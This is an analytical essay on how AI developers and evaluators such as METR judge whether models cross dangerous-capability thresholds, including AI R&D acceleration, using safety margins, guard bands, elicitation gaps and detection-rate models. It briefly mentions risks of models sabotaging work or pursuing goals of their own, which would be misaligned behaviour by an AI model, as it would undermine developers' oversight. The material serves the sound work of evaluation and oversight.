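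In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward "not crossed". The estimate, 1.97, was only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. "Less than 2" was therefore a poor description of what Anthropic knew, even though it was true of the estimate.

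METR's own assessment followed in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

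If we treat that interval as a range of plausible values, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is about 40%. The estimate is 0.1 from the threshold, and the uncertainty on that side is 0.9. The ratio of distance to uncertainty is therefore about 0.1, compared with 3.3 for the National Academies' detonator. No decision about whether the factor has reached 2 could be reliable with that much uncertainty so close to the threshold.

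The choice of data and method changed the estimate by more than its distance from the threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analyzing the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that the figure may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once the data included Anthropic's latest internal models. An outsider with access only to public models would have been somewhat more confident that Anthropic was below the threshold.

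The policy's baseline is also stricter than METR's because it is the fastest pace without much help from AI, rather than an average over 19 months. If the fastest stretch were 20% quicker than the average, 1.9 on METR's scale would be about 1.6 on the policy's.

The policy also requires that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. In METR's view, extra computing power doesn't explain the rest, though other factors mattered more in late 2025.

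A different kind of measure would have produced a verdict much earlier. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling what researchers get done. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, where the two matter equally, speeding up algorithms by some factor requires multiplying labor by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra gets a labor gain of 4 to 9 times, and thinks it may now be about 10 because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

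If we run the same model in reverse, doubling labor would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by only about 20% to 30%. A threshold of "twice as productive" would therefore have come well before one of "twice the pace". Anthropic's policy explicitly distinguishes between them.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic based its final verdict on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on whether the figure was 1.9 or 2.1. On November 2, it wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5, and Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted version, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".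 A day later, Anthropic announced in another filing that the company had met it.

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. METR (2026) had examined Mythos 5.2 in September. It thought the model was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but probably could not fully automate AI research, which is the other way to meet the threshold.

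The word "expect" in the policy decided the verdict. If the pace is already 1.9 times the old one and seems likely to keep rising, a forecast of 2 follows almost automatically. An acceleration growing by 10% in six months would pass 2 within that time. Allowing forecasts makes sense because benchmark results describe research that has already happened. Anthropic admitted in the November 2 filing that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterward.

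But a forecast replaces one uncertain quantity with another that is even harder for outsiders to check. The filing doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted them, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Outside readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's forecast was 2.1 or 4, or whether the verdict was close.

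### Whether a small change reversed any verdict

None of these verdicts is known to have flipped because of random error or a small change in elicitation. The clearest change came when further tests led OpenAI to move its verdict on Astra from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold". Opus 4's uplift trial result was close to the bar, but the bar didn't decide the verdict. Sonnet 4 passed a mark, possibly by luck, but its verdict didn't change. Precaution affected Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology verdicts more than noise did, and the choice of measure affected AI research verdicts more than noise did.

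However, this record can't show that reversals are rare. Someone would have to repeat the whole assessment on the same model to detect one, and developers normally run it once before a release. When they test again, they usually have a new model, so nobody can separate the effects of noise and progress.

#### The case that combined evidence makes verdicts robust

Defenders of current practice can point out that the pass-mark formula describes a single test, while no company bases its decision on just one. If five independent lines of evidence are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Without the uplift trial, Opus 4's assessment would still include a virology score above the upper mark and specialists who saw increased risk. Precaution adds further protection, because a company that acts when it can't rule out danger will go wrong only if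 a large error makes the model look safer than it is.

In another case, METR (2026) upheld a verdict despite finding its main evidence weak. Anthropic had concluded in February, based mainly on a staff survey, that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR found the survey too small and too coarse to show much, and discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because its own evaluations and several months without any public report of such automation supported the conclusion.

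The protection is weaker than the arithmetic implies because the lines of evidence share sources of error. For Opus 4, Deloitte graded the uplift trial, supplied the specialists who probed the model, wrote the 33 knowledge questions and helped develop the virology tasks. If its staff misjudged which steps of making a weapon are hardest, all four results could be wrong in the same direction. All four results also came from the same model with much the same tools. METR could correct the February report only because it had later evidence, which no developer has on release day.

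#### The case that discretion hides the instability

Critics can reply that judgment hides the cliff without removing it. Anthropic added safeguards for Opus 4, which scored below its bar, but not for Sonnet 4, which scored above a rule-out mark. Each decision is defensible, but together they mean that an outsider who knew every score and pass mark in advance could not have predicted the verdicts. Some combination of scores must still separate "add safeguards" from "don't", and a different group of careful people might put it elsewhere. The AI research threshold provides some evidence that they would. In the same week that Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had crossed that threshold, Anthropic was still saying that it might soon do so.

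Companies can also change the wording of the thresholds they judge against. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. A revision may well improve a threshold, as Anthropic argues, but verdicts from before and after it can't be compared as if they were repeats of the same test.

Comparisons with earlier models have a similar problem. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not exceed the weapons-related risk of Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same protections as an older model. This is reasonable for one release. Over a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, the increases can add up unnoticed, a risk Anthropic warned about in its creative biology test.

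The critics have the stronger argument about verdicts of "below the threshold". Needless safeguards don't endanger anyone, so it matters little whether a repeat of the Opus 4 assessment would have come out the same way. Judging a model safe when it isn't is dangerous, and precaution gives no protection against that mistake because the company has already decided not to apply it. Anthropic judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold despite its mixed virology scores. In September 2026, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. The public summary does not include a limit on how much uncertainty was acceptable.

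## Safety margins and other ways to decide near a threshold

A developer can decide before the test how far below the pass mark a score has to be to rule out a capability. This margin has to cover both random error and the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability that better elicitation would show. A longer test reduces random error but not the elicitation gap, so evaluators should calculate the two separately.

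### How far below the mark is far enough

Suppose the pass mark is 50%, the standard error of the score (the typical size of its random error) is 5 points, and the evaluators allow 10 points for better elicitation. They want 95% confidence that the model is below the mark. Only errors that make the model look too weak can produce a false "below", so they need a one-sided limit, which takes 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The highest score that rules out the capability is then

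50 − 10 − 1.645 × 5 ≈ 32%

A model that scores 40% is 10 points below the 50% threshold, but this test can't rule out that the model has reached it. In the weapons laboratories' terms, the margin is 10 points and the uncertainty is about 18, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 0.55. A score of 25% would give a ratio of 1.4, which is enough under the convention that the ratio must exceed 1.

A longer test raises the limit, but only so far:

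| Tasks in the test | Highest score that rules out the capability |
|---|---|
| 40 | 28% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 400 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 39% |

Adding tasks cannot raise the limit above 40%, because the last 10 points depend on elicitation. The model in the invented case solved 17 of its 40 networks, but it would have had to solve 11 or fewer to be judged below the threshold. This rule therefore changes its verdict from "has not reached" to "cannot be shown to be below".

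Adding the two figures is safer than taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is how engineers often combine independent errors. The square-root method would shrink the 18 points to 13 and raise the limit to 37%. It makes sense when errors can cancel, but the elicitation gap runs in one direction, since an attacker who finds a better method only makes the model more dangerous.

The 10-point allowance is the weakest part of the calculation. In AISI's illustration, a bigger token budget alone raises a model from 5% to 30%, a gain of 25 points. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so an allowance measured on last year's model may be too small for this year's.

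### Guard bands in measurement standards

Inspectors who check scales, speed cameras and waste water have a standard method for results near a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to an item's true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The interval between them is the guard band.

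One of the guide's examples is waste water that may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per liter. Suppose a laboratory's standard uncertainty is 1 nanogram. If it accepts every sample that measures 10 or less, it has about a 50% chance of being wrong about a sample that measures almost exactly 10. With a guard band of two standard uncertainties, it accepts only samples that measure 8 or less, and the chance that an accepted sample exceeds the limit is at most 2.3%. But it also rejects more water that meets the limit.

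A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. If a police radar has an uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at a reading of about 107 or higher. A developer that added safeguards only after clear proof of danger would likewise be giving its model the benefit of the doubt.

AI evaluators could use both bands. In the worked example, a score below 32% would rule the capability out, and one above 58% would rule it in, provided the model hadn't cheated. A score in between would mean "cannot rule out". The band below the mark is wider because better elicitation could overturn only a verdict of "below". Anthropic's virology marks for Opus 4, at 50% and 80%, worked the same way.

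The method transfers imperfectly to AI evaluation. OIML assumes that the laboratory has corrected for every significant systematic error it knows of. AI evaluators know about the elicitation gap but can't correct for it, so they have to include a guess at its size in the guard band. The number of wrong decisions also depends on how often items fall near the limit. A factory can aim for the middle of the permitted range, so its products rarely come close to the limit. But AI developers release steadily stronger models, so every series that becomes dangerous passes through the guard band first, unless ability jumps past it between releases.

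### Testing how far the conditions can be pushed

Newcomer and Bierbaum's *A Framework and Taxonomy for the Design and Analysis of Margins* describes a way to replace part of that guess with measurements. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs components for nuclear weapons, and they distinguish two quantities that engineers there called "margin". A performance margin is the difference between a component's output and the required output under its specified conditions. A design margin is how far beyond those conditions engineers can push the component before it fails.

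For an AI test, the performance margin is the number of points between the score and the pass mark. The design margin is how much more elicitation the model would need to reach the mark. AISI's illustrative model scores 30% at 50 million tokens and gains 5.4 points each time the token budget doubles. With a pass mark of 50%, its performance margin is 20 points. If the trend continued, its design margin would be 3.7 doublings, and it would reach the mark at about 650 million tokens. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so closing the 20-point gap would cost roughly $130 per attempt.

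If developers published scores at several budgets and with several scaffolds, readers could make this calculation themselves. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for something similar. Companies that sign the code tell the Commission's AI Office how they elicited the model and how its scores compare across evaluation settings, and they supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

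Such a curve is still a guess beyond the last setting tested. Newcomer and Bierbaum warn that engineers usually push one condition at a time and so miss interactions between conditions. An evaluator who tests a larger token budget and a new scaffold separately may likewise underestimate their combined effect.

A second group should repeat the evaluation with its own tasks and its own elicitation, which helps with errors that the first team can't see in its own work. In METR's example protocol from March 2024, the test of elicitation is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance, and the surest way to find out is to have another team try.

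If two groups run comparable tests and get different scores, the higher score deserves more weight, because a score is a lower bound on ability. Luck inflates the higher score only modestly, by about 3 points on average when each score has a standard error of 5 points.

### Buffers for the time between tests

A margin that is wide enough on the day of the test may be too narrow a few months later. Google DeepMind accounted for this in the first version of its framework, in 2024, by calling for early-warning evaluations with a safety buffer large enough to cover the gap between rounds of testing. In the current version, Google calls the early-warning levels "alert thresholds".

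The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a developer is worried about a time horizon of 40 hours and tests every six months. If horizons double every 4.3 months, they grow 2.6-fold between tests, so the developer should set its alarm at about 15 hours. With the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the alarm should be set at about 13 hours. If the true horizon could also be twice the measured one, it should be set at half that, between 6 and 8 hours. The developer would then have to respond to models whose measured horizon is a fifth or less of the one it is worried about.

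More frequent testing allows a smaller buffer but leaves less time for each test. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. It also admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer its original policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up. It could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed little risk while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

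METR's protocol combines most of these adjustments. Evaluators measure a model's time horizon, raise it to allow for further elicitation and planned scaling, and compare the result with a threshold. If the 95% interval includes the threshold, they either rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold or treat the model as above it. The protocol calls for a statistical correction when evaluators choose to rerun the tasks, because each repeat is another chance for the interval to fall below the threshold by luck.

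The only threshold METR suggested, which it called very conservative, was a horizon of one hour. It thought a model below that was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold scale-up. The leading models passed one hour long ago, so this bound no longer applies to them.

### Why tests lag behind the systems they measure

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model the problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and give each AI system a true level, y_t. The tests detect danger at level y at a rate r(y), called their sensitivity. Evaluators take the highest level detected as their estimate. The theory assumes there are no false positives, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

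The chance that the tests have noticed an AI system crossing a threshold y* is

1 − exp(−∫ r(y) dy)

where the integral runs from y* to y_t. With a constant sensitivity k, this becomes 1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*)). At the threshold itself the chance is zero, because only tests above y* can reveal a crossing, and the system can't yet pass any of those. The chance grows as the system moves further past the threshold, and the estimate typically trails the truth by about 1/k.

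In the main example, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. The strong tests are four times as sensitive as the weak ones, and the published results correspond to k = 2 and k = 0.5. The table shows the chance that evaluators still haven't detected the crossing by the time a system reaches level 10.

| Tests | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at every level | Just under 10% | Almost 0 |
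| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | 40% | About 10% |
| Same drop, but with the threshold set above it | Over 80% | Over 80% |

In the last row, strong tests for lesser dangers don't help, because nearly all the sensitivity is below the threshold. METR's old task suite similarly gave good measurements at a few hours but almost none above 16 hours.

The formula also gives how large a buffer tests of a given quality need. To have a 95% chance of an alarm by the time a system reaches y*, evaluators have to set the alarm 3/k levels lower, since exp(−3) is about 5%. For the strong tests that is 1.5 levels, which puts the alarm at 3.5. For the weak tests it is 6 levels, which is more than the whole distance from zero to the threshold, so no buffer can make up for the tests' insensitivity.

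Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. Evaluators who test only near the frontier fall further behind over time, while those who test only around a distant threshold may see no trend toward it and conclude there is no hurry. In a simulation of competition between companies, investment in new tests is high at first and then falls. The estimates improve for a while and everyone comes to trust them, but then a large error appears just past the threshold.

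These numbers are all illustrative. Bova and colleagues considered applying the theory to real evaluations by Apollo Research and METR but found the sensitivities hard to infer from published results. Because the theory leaves out false positives, it makes every extra test look beneficial and can't be used to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for a buffer.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

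Once evaluators accept a third verdict, the developer needs a rule for what to do when they reach it. When a model clears the known bottlenecks, a developer can run a full simulation or, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, add precautionary safeguards. Those safeguards settle what to do about one threshold, but the developer still has to check whether the model has reached the next. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic had to run a follow-up assessment while it upgraded a model's safeguards, to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

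Precaution is easiest when the required response takes little work. If a model crossed Anthropic's old threshold for AI research, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. As it became harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic promised to write sabotage risk reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Much less depended on the verdict after that, because the promise applied whether or not a model had crossed the threshold.

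Safeguards can also tighten in stages. In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" below some of its critical capability levels, with milder safeguards to match the smaller risk. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. The European code's examples include staged access, such as starting with vetted users and expanding gradually.

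Suppose a developer replaces one large step in safeguards with five small ones. Each wrong verdict then creates a mismatch between safeguards and ability that is a fifth as large, but models are near a boundary five times as often, so the average mismatch stays the same. Large mismatches become rare, however, which helps a lot if a model with no protection is far more than five times as dangerous as one that is a single step short of the safeguards it needs. Some decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights, have no intermediate stage.

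Anthropic's current policy goes further by relying less on thresholds. According to AiNews, the company found that models could fall in a "zone of ambiguity" around a threshold. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its public models and some internal ones. GovAI explains that the old system gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A report can describe a risk as low but rising without requiring Anthropic to decide whether to declare a threshold reached.

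The company still has to make this choice when it decides whether to release a model, and outsiders then have less to compare the decision with. GovAI points out that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that the policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review.

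### Whether a buffer only moves the problem

A guard band doesn't remove the jump in the verdict. With the limit at 32%, a model whose true average is 32% gets a different verdict in half of all pairs of repeats, just as a model at 50% did before. But the kinds of mistake change, as the chances of a "below" verdict in the worked example show:

| Model's true average on the test | Mark of 50% alone | Limit of 32% |
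|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 30% | Over 99.9% | 64% |
| 35% | 99.9% | 26% |
| 40% | 98% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | Under 0.1% |

If the 10-point allowance is right, a model that averages 40% on the test could reach the pass mark in an attacker's hands. The plain rule would clear that model 98% of the time, and the guarded rule would clear it 5% of the time. The guarded rule moves the unstable region to average scores around 32%, where a wrong verdict usually means unnecessary filters. This is an improvement, although the verdict is no easier to reproduce.

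The drawback is false alarms. A model that averages 35% could reach only 45% with better elicitation, yet it fails the guarded rule about three times in four. If that happens release after release and nothing goes wrong, customers and managers will ask why the buffer is so wide.

Existing policies give developers ways to narrow the safety margin. When a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, Google may update the threshold as part of its response. This is sensible if the threshold was badly calibrated, but Google makes the decision after seeing the result. METR warned in 2024 that developers who update their tests after a model crosses a threshold might face intense pressure to build new ones that give the desired result. Bova and colleagues list the related danger that people may dismiss the first warnings as false positives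 and then work on justifying the dismissal, especially close to a deadline.

One defense is to fix the rule in advance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the European code makes companies define measurable risk tiers beforehand so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. But a company that writes its own policy can also rewrite it. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, one critic argued that a promise to pause isn't a commitment if the company can change it at any time. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. Both can be right, and that is a reason to have someone outside the company approve changes to a buffer, especially while a model is inside it.

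Developers can also keep their first response to an alarm modest. METR thought that developers who reached a conservative threshold should often pause and build better tests rather than pay for safeguards against a danger that might not exist. But a pause is modest only if the developer can wait without losing much, and its competitors may not wait.

Critics of discretion would prefer a number, because outsiders can check whether a score is below 32% but not whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest edition, objects that Google still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. Defenders of discretion can reply that the 32% also depends on judgments, about the pass mark and the 10 points for elicitation, and that a precise figure can make those judgments look more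 solid than they are. A developer could combine the two approaches by publishing the calculation before the test, following it by default, and explaining any departure in writing.

Companies that sign the European Commission's code must include a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, improvements after the test and safeguards that fail. They must describe the margin to the AI Office and say under what conditions their reasoning would no longer hold. But the code sets no minimum size for the margin. In the worked example, a company that allowed 5 points for better elicitation would clear any model scoring below 37%, while one that allowed 20 would clear only those below 22%. Only the first company would clear a model that scored 30%.
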